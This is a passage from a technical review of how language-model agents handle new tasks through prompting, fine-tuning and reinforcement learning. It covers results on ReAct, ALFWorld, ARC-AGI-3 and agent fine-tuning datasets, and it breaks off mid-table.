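Proving that a suitable prompt exists doesn't provide a practical way to find one for a real model. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for prompts made of ordinary text. Given a transformer and a set of questions with correct answers, the task is to decide whether some prompt of reasonable length brings the model's loss on those answers below a target. The paper proves that this task is NP-complete, even for a single question. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result, and prompt optimisers like GEPA often find good prompts. However, they can't guarantee that a prompt is the best one or, when they fail, show that no prompt meets the target.

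With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are only $V^L$ prompts of length $L$, so a fixed model that always picks its most probable token can produce at most $V^L$ different answers to a question. When answers are longer than the prompt, there are far more possible answers than prompts. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 different completions. A short prompt therefore can't contain a long list of unpredictable facts, though it can point the agent to a database that does.

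Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers with low loss using prompts of reasonable length. They reconcile this with Qiu's theorem by noting that Qiu's transformer is specially constructed. Two other differences seem just as important. First, Qiu's transformer uses idealised, all-or-nothing attention with exact arithmetic, while Yu and colleagues use ordinary, graded attention. Second, Qiu's transformer may write a long chain of thought from which a separate procedure extracts the answer, while Yu and colleagues require the model to output the answer itself.

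Even a prompt that works on every example may fail on new questions. Yu and colleagues prove that with $N$ examples and a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, the success rate of any prompt of up to $L$ tokens on new questions differs from its rate on the examples by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, a guarantee of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes more than eight million examples. Builders get by with a few dozen, presumably because a sensible instruction in plain English is nothing like the worst possible string of 1,000 tokens.

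### How little information it takes to adapt a model

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pre-training. If it is right, fine-tuning also adds little to them. The main evidence for it in 2023 was that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could turn a pre-trained model into one that follows instructions well.

Critics replied that on many tasks, performance keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arose because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. If $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\delta$ a target score on a task $T$, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program $P$ that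 reaches the target with access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The program can contain a compressed prompt, set of training examples or LoRA adapter, so prompting and fine-tuning can be measured on the same scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the results are upper limits on it, set by the best programs the researchers found.

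Those programs were short. On GSM8K, the set of mathematics word problems, three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program about the size of a small photo file, and even much longer programs hardly improved on that. The shortest programs generally used prompts, medium-length ones used training examples, and the longest used adapters.

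For tasks like these, prompting and fine-tuning both evidently rely on what the model already contains. Fine-tuning can carry more information than a prompt and reach higher scores. Fine-tuning by the model's maker seems to raise scores further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pre-trained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 82.8% from the version its maker had trained further. But that further training included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the gain.

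None of this applies to information that pre-training never covered. Giving a model a list of 10,000 arbitrary prices takes about the same number of bits whether or not the model is good at arithmetic.

### Training on facts the model doesn't have

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning adds facts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on questions it had to answer from memory, and varied the share whose answers it didn't already have. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it began to give more false answers to other questions, and a larger share of new facts made this worse. So fine-tuning does add facts, but it also makes the model somewhat less reliable on facts it already had.

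*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two possible reasons why fine-tuning on new knowledge can cause hallucinations. In one study, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way they had learned to answer the unfamiliar questions in their training data. In another, the newly learned answers became more probable even where they were irrelevant. The paper also notes that most of this research covers question answering without tools.

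An agent with a search tool can search instead of answering from memory. If a model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating its training examples, then examples of searching before answering should teach it to search. That would fit Yao and colleagues' results from training models to look things up.

### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it questions that required some inference. They mostly used invented words so that the information would be new to the model. For example, one document stated that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the matching test question asked whether glon are more or less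 dangerous than femp.

One test used an existing dataset about fictional celebrities. The training text might identify Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film, and the model then had to pick that film's director from four names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly all of these questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose a name that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training, and Daphne Barrington had appeared only at the beginning.

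The advantage of the prompt was smaller in the other tests:

- On 100 invented comparisons like the one about femp and glon, the prompt still did better, but by less.
- On 69 sets of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", the prompt was much better at drawing the conclusion.
- On 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories of animals and objects, the prompt was moderately better overall. It hardly helped with categories for which the articles gave only one fact. Fine-tuning alone handled some reversed statements here, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer.

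Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on procedures. They invented a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions, showed the model some combinations of the rules and tested it on others. Prompting again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

They then improved fine-tuning by having a model expand the training data. Given the documents in its prompt, the model wrote rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which the researchers added to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. The conclusions were already implicit in the original documents, but fine-tuning worked much better when they were written out.

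These results are strong evidence that knowledge can be useful without being in the weights. However, they come from one model, and Lampinen and colleagues scored it on which answer it assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason at length first. The prompt for every question also had to contain the documents, or an eighth of them for the largest datasets. A builder with too many documents to fit in the prompt would need a search tool, and the agent would then depend on finding the right document.

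### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement fine-tuning gives a model a new ability, the model must have found it by trial and error. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement fine-tuning mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

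$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B in 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful when it gets only one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

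Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts each before reinforcement learning than after it. In another run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the models' success before reinforcement learning. People read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the model rarely solved before this training, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

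A likely reason is that reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from a problem when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this explanation and proposes training on a planned sequence of problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines why models lose the ability to solve some problems after training. It attributes the loss to problems that the original model solves only occasionally, where training commits the model to one approach and the rare correct solutions disappear.

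Distillation had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the distilled version stayed well ahead however many attempts the models were given. So a model can gain abilities from fine-tuning when the training data comes from a model that already has them.

Other researchers think reinforcement learning can also create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it improves small steps the model can already manage, and that these steps then combine into solutions the model could not produce before. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes about one attempt in a billion. Raising each step to 90% brings the success rate to 4%, so the model sometimes finishes a task it almost never finished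 before, even though no single step is new.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that the lack of repeated interaction with an environment might explain their result, and agents' tasks involve just this kind of interaction. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction in each attempt. On tasks that required an agent to combine several uses of a tool, the agent trained with reinforcement learning increased its lead over the original model as the number of attempts grew. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds the same for three training algorithms and several models, in tests that include a grid-navigation game, multi-turn programming and Terminal-Bench.

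Zhai and Shao also report that imitation on matched training data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, whereas Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened it. The difference may be due to the teacher, since a student can gain a lot from solutions far beyond its own level but may only become less varied if it could already have produced nearly everything in the demonstrations.

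So for agents the evidence now favours the view that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. It doesn't quite establish that training creates new abilities in the strict sense, because an untrained model that fails after many attempts might still succeed with a better prompt. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of the untrained models' prompts. This distinction may not matter much to a builder. An agent that books flights can't make 256 attempts and keep the best one, so raising its success rate from 1% to 90% is very useful even if the model already had the ability.

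### An API released after training

Suppose a courier company releases an API after an agent's model has finished training. To book a collection, the agent must call `quote`, which returns a price code, and pass that code to `book` within ten minutes. The builder must give the agent a fact (the time limit), two tool descriptions and a procedure.

| Method | What it supplies | Main cost | If the API changes |
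|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | The full rules, including rare cases | More text to read at every step | Edit the text |
| Fine-tuning on example calls | The habits that the examples show | Making and checking examples, then training | Make new examples and train again |
| Continued pre-training | Broad familiarity with many APIs | Training on billions of tokens | Update the data and train again |

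The first thing to try is putting the documentation in the prompt. If it takes up 1,500 tokens and a booking takes eight steps, the agent reads 12,000 extra tokens per booking, which is inexpensive unless there are very many bookings. If the company renames `book` to `reserve`, the builder changes one word in the prompt and the next booking uses the new name. This requires a model that can already read documentation and write valid calls, as current models can.

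Fine-tuning would remove most of that extra reading. The number of examples can be small. Two earlier training datasets listed by Jiang and colleagues, Gorilla and xLAM, average about 10 and 16 samples per API. But someone has to produce the examples, most easily by running a prompted agent that has the documentation. If none of the examples includes an expired price code, the model may never learn about the time limit. The results of Lampinen and colleagues suggest adding written conclusions from the documentation to the training data, such as what to do when a code is 11 minutes old.

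After the renaming, the fine-tuned model would still tend to call `book`. An error message might lead it to the new name during the task, and the builder could add a correction to the prompt, but the model's trained habit would make that correction less reliable. Fine-tuning is therefore a better choice for an API that is stable and heavily used.

Continued pre-training makes little sense for one API. The *Hephaestus* corpus has 103 billion tokens and covers 76,537 APIs, an average of about 1.3 million tokens per API if we include the general text and code. A single new API would be a tiny part of such a corpus, and the training would take far longer than writing a page of documentation. This training might improve a model's skill at using APIs in general, including ones that appear later, but the courier's particular rules would still have to come from the documentation.

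## Unseen tasks: how prompted agents fare

A task can be new to an agent because it involves new commands, as with the courier company's API, which was released after training. It can also have a new goal or setting, and a prompted agent may handle one kind of novelty well and fail completely at another. Papers often use "unseen" for any of these, which explains some of the disagreement about whether prompted agents generalise.

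### Four degrees of "unseen"

A task has a goal, an environment with its own rules, and an interface, meaning the commands an agent can issue and the form in which it receives observations. Compared with the exemplars in the prompt, a task can be unseen in four ways:

- A new instance has the same type of goal with different details. The exemplar puts a spray bottle on a toilet, and the agent must put a pepper shaker in a drawer.
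- A new task type needs a different series of steps in the same environment, such as heating an egg.
- A new environment has different objects and rules, such as an online shop.
- A new interface has different commands or observations, even if the errand is the same. The agent might have to call a function instead of typing "take spraybottle 2".

These can overlap, since a new environment usually has a new interface too. They also describe only what is new relative to the prompt, and the same task may have appeared in the backbone's training data.

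Yao and colleagues claim that ReAct generalises strongly to new instances. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, tested ReAct in the same simulated household, ALFWorld, and found that it generalised very poorly. They can both be right, because the worst results in the later paper come from new types of task rather than new instances. Neither paper covers entirely new environments. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation built a set of games to test agents in such environments and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

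| Test | What the prompt contained | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct on ALFWorld | Two exemplars of the same task type | Instance |
| ReAct with mismatched exemplars | Two exemplars of another task type | Task type |
| AdaPlanner's transfer test | One demonstration of "put" | Task type (the other five) |
| Voyager in a fresh world | Programs from an earlier world | Task type, with the same game and commands |
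| ARC-AGI-3 | No exemplars or rules | Environment |
| *RoadmapBench* in two harnesses | Each harness's own tool descriptions | Interface |

Strong current models seem to handle a new interface well if the prompt describes it. In *RoadmapBench*, switching the harness, and with it the whole command format, changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by no more than a point.

### ReAct's result on household tasks

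Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games that were not in the training set, with exemplars that always matched the game's task type. The results therefore measure performance on new instances of task types shown in the prompt. PaLM-540B's best result was 71%, and its average over the six sets of exemplars was 57%. The imitation learner BUTLER reached 37% in the best of its eight runs.

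ReAct did not beat BUTLER on every type of task. When the task was to examine an object under a lamp, ReAct's best result was 78% and BUTLER's was 22%, but BUTLER completed every cooling task while ReAct completed 86%. On tasks with two objects to move, ReAct completed only 41%, the same as a prompt without thoughts. Yao and colleagues also mention a stronger trained agent, the small model GPT-2 fine-tuned on 3,553 tasks, but they left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

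ReAct's often-quoted win over reinforcement learning comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop, not from ALFWorld. Prompted with one example, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 shopping instructions. An agent trained on 1,012 human trajectories succeeded on 29.1%, and one further trained with reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions succeeded on 28.7%. Human experts reached 59.6%. Every instruction asks for a product with certain features, so WebShop also tests agents on new instances of the same kind of task.

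Yao and colleagues call ReAct robust to the choice of exemplars because even its worst set on ALFWorld, which scored 48%, beat BUTLER and the best prompt without thoughts. But all six sets matched the task type, so the claim applies only to the choice among suitable exemplars, and someone still has to identify each task's type before the agent starts.

### Exemplars that don't match the task

Bhambri and colleagues varied where the thoughts appear in ReAct's prompts, what the thoughts contain, and how closely the exemplars resemble the task. They ran two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 ALFWorld games. To save money, they ran Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 on 60 games each.

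When Bhambri and colleagues moved all of an exemplar's thoughts to its beginning, instead of placing them between actions, the success rate of every GPT model rose by 11 to 20 points and Claude's fell from 56.6% to 50%. They then replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a sentence about taking a deep breath and working step by step. The two versions of GPT-4 gained about 10 and 13 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 2, while GPT-3.5-Instruct lost about 10 and Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%. The researchers conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence. The GPT-4 results suggest that those models didn't need helpful thoughts, but Claude's success rate nearly halved.

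For the similarity test, they changed the exemplars in several ways. One version replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, while the game kept the original names. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint of the same work, lists the replacements, which include "cupboard" for "cabinet" and the less plausible "amexcard" for "creditcard". Other versions took one or both exemplars from another task type, or used six exemplars, one for each type. The figures are percentages of games completed.

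| Model | Original ReAct prompt | No thoughts | Synonyms | One exemplar of another type | Both of another type | One of every type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 44 | 47.6 | 17.9 | 5.2 | Prompt too long |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3 | Not tested | 13.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 20 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
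| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 43.3 | 50 | 60 | 6.6 | 50 |

When both exemplars came from another task type, every model nearly always failed. GPT-3.5-Instruct also did much worse when the exemplars came from a closely related task. Its success at putting two objects somewhere fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed how to put one object there. Heating an object in ALFWorld includes putting it in a microwave, yet exemplars of heating reduced success on simple "put" tasks from 18% to 0%. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance depends on how similar the exemplars are to the task, and that the models were doing something close to retrieval when they appeared to reason.

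The evidence for the main finding is strong, since drops of 20 to 50 points in five models are far too large to be chance. Some of the wider conclusions go further than the data. Bhambri and colleagues argue that ReAct burdens the builder with writing examples specific to each instance. But when they changed the destination in the exemplars and added pointless repeated actions, the five models lost only about 4 points on average. A prompt with one exemplar of every type worked roughly as well as the original, so a builder needs an example for each task type, and the agent can find the relevant one. (The matching exemplar always came last in this prompt, the position that had worked best with GPT-3.5-Turbo.)

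The low scores also partly reflect trouble with the format. GPT-4o completed no games under any prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the harness couldn't parse. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser so that all the models would be treated alike. GPT-3.5-Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 80% of the time. GPT-4 had completed 78% of ALFWorld tasks in *AgentBench*, where it also wrote a thought each turn, so its 23–27% here probably reflects this harness more than GPT-4's ability.

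The WebShop results are harder to interpret. No model exceeded 8%, with or without thoughts, compared with the 40% that Yao and colleagues reported. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their random choice of instructions broke some resemblance between the exemplars and the tests. But Yao and colleagues also used 500 instructions with a single exemplar, and GPT-3 reached 35.8% in their version. Some other difference in the set-up seems more likely to explain the gap.

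### Why a mismatched exemplar misleads

An exemplar combines a format, a procedure and an answer pattern. The format is the exact wording of commands. The procedure is a general method, such as listing the places an object is likely to be and checking them one by one. The answer pattern is the specific sequence of actions that solved the example, such as finding the object, taking it, going to the destination and putting it down.

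Suppose the prompt contains only the spray-bottle trajectory, and the agent must put a soap bottle on the toilet in one game and a heated egg on the countertop in another.

| Part of the exemplar | Soap bottle on the toilet | Heated egg on the countertop |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Covers every command | Has no command for heating |
| Procedure | Works unchanged | Works, if the agent looks in places where eggs are likely to be |
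| Answer pattern | Works with a new object | Leaves a cold egg on the countertop |

The agent can complete the soap bottle task by copying the exemplar and changing one name. The egg task requires it to keep the exemplar's format and procedure but discard the answer pattern, and the prompt doesn't mark the boundaries between them. A model that mostly continues the pattern in the prompt will put the egg down too early.

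Bhambri and colleagues report that the models in these tests copied the exemplars closely, reproducing the steps shown and writing no thoughts if the exemplars had none. Copying would also explain the two-object result, because an agent that follows a one-object pattern stops after the first object. Missing commands can't explain this result, since moving two objects takes the same commands as moving one.

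Some of the other failures probably occur because the prompt doesn't list the game's commands. ReAct's prompt for ALFWorld has one short sentence of instruction before the exemplars, so an agent that has only seen "put" examples must guess how the game wants it to phrase "heat". A list of commands would supply the missing information. ALFWorld also gives no credit for partial success. Bhambri and colleagues note that different task types share up to 80% of their actions, but an agent that gets the shared actions right and misses the heating step still fails.

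Exemplars of several types help with both problems. They cover more of the commands, and they show that the sequence of steps changes with the goal while the search method stays the same.

### Voyager in a new world

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that saves its successful programs as skills, is the usual counterexample to the claim that prompted agents can't handle new tasks. Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, placed it in a new world and set four tasks the agent hadn't done before: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. Each system had three attempts at each task, of up to 50 prompting rounds each.

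| System | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 |
| Voyager without its saved skills | 11 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skills | 4 |
| AutoGPT | 0 |
| ReAct | 0 |
| Reflexion | 0 |

The skills cut the number of rounds Voyager needed per task from about 30 to about 19. But it succeeded almost as often without them, so most of its ability to handle these tasks came from GPT-4 and the cycle of running a program and reading the errors. The tasks were new only to Voyager's skill library, since GPT-4 can probably recall from pre-training how to make a compass in Minecraft.

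Wang and colleagues take the zeros as evidence that other techniques struggle to generalise, but their own earlier results suggest a simpler explanation, that these agents were already poor at Minecraft. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool, the easiest goal in the game's progression, so they had no success to generalise from. AutoGPT had needed 92 rounds on average to make its first wooden tool, so it had almost no chance of making a diamond one within the limit of 50. The test is good evidence that a prompted agent can complete new types of task in a familiar game, but it reveals little about which prompting methods generalise best.

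### Agents with no exemplars

If mismatched worked examples mislead an agent, a builder could supply only documentation. Wong and colleagues did this in their basic prompt, which contained a game's manual but no worked examples. Their four open models then had median scores of 34 to 42 in a two-armed gambling game, compared with a human score of 45. In rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, the models scored 17 to 22, compared with 43 for humans. In the Tower of Hanoi, no model's median was above two disks out of three. These comparisons with humans are rough because the human scores come from slightly different conditions.

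These models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, could evidently follow a manual well enough to play but not to plan. Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for their poor planning, since the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't even give the agent a manual, so the agent has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each of its 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The system prompt has five short sentences and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers avoided numbers, letters and recognisable pictures. To check that the games differ from each other, they tested whether one program could solve two games in at most half the length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers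 considered only games that at least two people had completed.

The score rewards efficiency. If a good human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

and later levels count for more. The harness stops an agent that takes about five times as many actions as a person, so the lowest score for a completed level is roughly $(1/5)^2$, or 4%. An overall score below 1% therefore means that the agent failed to complete most levels, and not just that it was slow.

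In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC Prize's games, but later models did far better. ARC Prize tests them on 55 private games, in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's own reasoning between requests, and condenses the history when it gets long.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
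|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. Those for Gemini and in the last two rows come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for Astra's near-perfect result. The harness clearly matters, and The Decoder notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. But Astra's harness contains no information about the games and only lets the agent keep what it has worked out. Even without it, Astra scored more than 100 times as much as the best model in March.

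According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan. The model thus wrote for itself during play what people had to supply to ReAct in exemplars. Its weights didn't change, so everything it learned about a game was in the context. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that prompted agents generalise poorly to unseen tasks.

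It is a counterexample only for the strongest backbones. Results that ARC Prize published in October 2026 include 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although these models score 89% and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which the solver sees worked examples of each rule. Managing without examples seems to depend more on the backbone than learning from them does.

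### How unfamiliar the games are

The ARC-AGI-3 games are new but may use familiar ideas. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that both people and language models guess some of the mechanisms before triggering them, by analogy with things they already know. The paper recommends harder tests with rules that contradict common sense. One existing example is Mars, a game that changes how terrain and characters behave, so an agent has to discover the rules through interaction.

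Models may also have trained on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In its tests, Gemini 3's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the private ones different. A developer could still generate thousands of similar games for training, so a high score could come from practice on this kind of game rather than a general ability to adapt.

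The problem that Bhambri and colleagues identified largely disappears for a model that needs no exemplars, because the prompt contains no wrong solution to copy. But a model that succeeds without exemplars might still copy a misleading one. Training can cause a similar mistake. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one of three common failures is mistaking an unfamiliar game for another game. The misleading pattern then comes from the model's weights, and a builder can't remove it as easily as an exemplar.

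### Whether optimised prompts overfit

A prompt overfits if it does well on the tasks used to develop it and worse on new ones. This can happen even if nobody writes anything specific to those tasks, simply because someone tries many prompts and keeps the best. Suppose $K$ prompts are all equally good, and a builder tests each on $n$ tasks. The best observed success rate will exceed the true rate by an average of at most

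$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}.$$

This limit is 17 percentage points with 20 prompts and 50 tasks, and falls to about 5 if there are 500 tasks. ReAct's 71% on ALFWorld is the best of six results on the test games themselves, 14 points above their average of 57%. Luck of this kind would account for at most 8 of those points on average, so some sets of exemplars were probably better than others. The average is still the safer estimate for a builder who has no test games for choosing exemplars.

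Harnesses can overfit too. In an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves, which would be useless in any other game. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game the researchers hadn't worked with, and left it at 0% on another. The foundation cites this as clear evidence that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but the harness did carry over to one of the two.

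In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. The method isn't tied to particular games and could well work on new ones. However, its designers could see all the public games, and they reran the weaker attempts with a stronger setting and kept the better score. Only a test on the private games would show how much of the gain carries over to new games.

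Automatic optimisers such as GEPA, which rewrites a prompt after reading failed attempts, reduce the effect of luck by scoring candidate prompts on a separate validation set. This helps prevent overfitting to particular questions, though the protection weakens as they compare more candidates. The prompt can still overfit to a type of task, because the validation questions are of the same type. For example, GEPA's instruction to search for the region instead of the parish is useful for questions that need two searches, but not for a task such as finding a soap bottle. Rules about how to phrase an answer, which produced much of GEPA's gain on one mathematics test, may not help on a test with a different marking scheme.

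Agrawal and colleagues optimised a separate prompt for each benchmark, so they tested prompts on new instances of the same tasks, not on new task types. Even when they moved prompts to another model, the tasks stayed the same. A direct test of transfer to new task types would be to optimise a prompt on five of ALFWorld's task types and run it on the sixth, much as Bhambri and colleagues did with exemplars. The result would matter most for a general assistant, whose builder can't list the task types in advance. It would matter less for an agent that only books courier collections, because its prompt doesn't need to work for other tasks.

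## Unseen tasks: how fine-tuned agents fare

Prompted agents often fail at a new type of task because they copy an exemplar that doesn't fit it. Training on thousands of trajectories could prevent this by showing a model many ways to solve a task, or make it worse by fixing unsuitable habits in the weights. Researchers check by training a model on some tasks or environments (held-in) and testing it on others (held-out).

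### Early gains on held-out tasks

The first results looked promising. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on trajectories from six environments to produce the AgentLM models, then tested them on six other tasks, including simulated science experiments, a card game and browsing realistic websites. They report that AgentLM-70B did about as well as GPT-3.5. Because the training removed many basic errors, they think Llama 2 already had the ability to do agent tasks and the training brought it out.

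Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBank*, thought this dataset was too small to produce a general ability, especially in smaller models. They collected 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks. Keeping only GPT-4's successes biases the data towards easy tasks. To reduce this bias, on some tasks they showed GPT-4 its failed attempts and the correct answers, had it write new trajectories, and ran the new actions to check that they worked. They trained Llama 2 on these trajectories, mixed with general and code data, and named the models Samoyed.

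| Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| AgentLM-7B | 26.7 | 21.9 |
| Samoyed-7B | 41.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 21.7 | 25.6 |
| AgentLM-13B | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| Samoyed-13B | 50.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2 | 41.3 |

"Held-in" here means Samoyed's training tasks, only some of which AgentLM had trained on. On held-out tasks, Samoyed gained 24 points at the smaller size and 20 at the larger, while AgentLM gained 16 and 8. Both Samoyed models scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the held-in tasks but lower on the held-out ones, so a prompted agent with a stronger backbone still generalised better.

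There are three reasons to discount these gains somewhat. Over half of AgentLM-7B's held-out gain comes from one task, using a Linux command line, and AgentLM had trained on a different set of Linux command-line tasks. Vicuna-13B, trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, also did better on the held-out tasks than AgentLM-13B. Such conversations made up four fifths of AgentLM's training mixture, so they may account for much of its improvement. The Llama 2 models also scored so low before this training that learning to follow instructions and write valid commands would have raised their scores on almost any task.

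Other early results were weaker. In *FireAct*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA. It then scored 44.0% on Bamboogle, a similar set of multi-step questions, compared with 40.8% for the prompted agent. Bamboogle has only 126 questions, so the difference is four questions and could easily be chance. The training hardly carried over to StrategyQA or MMLU, which have different kinds of questions.

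Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, found that models trained on existing agent datasets did well on held-in tasks but poorly on held-out ones, where they made formatting errors and kept repeating the same mistake. The researchers attributed this to overfitting to a few hand-made environments. They generated many varied environments and trained models on trajectories in which the agent makes a mistake, reads the feedback and corrects itself, and these models generalised better. Filtering tends to produce datasets of flawless trajectories, which contain few examples of recovering from an error.

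### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Reinforcement fine-tuning might generalise better than imitation because the model learns from its own attempts, mistakes included. In March 2026 Xi and colleagues tested this with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They used five environments: WebShop (the simulated shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items through text commands), ALFWorld (the simulated household) and BabyAI (finding and moving objects on a grid). They trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five, with eight attempts per task. These are the 7B model's average scores, with held-in results in bold:

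| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
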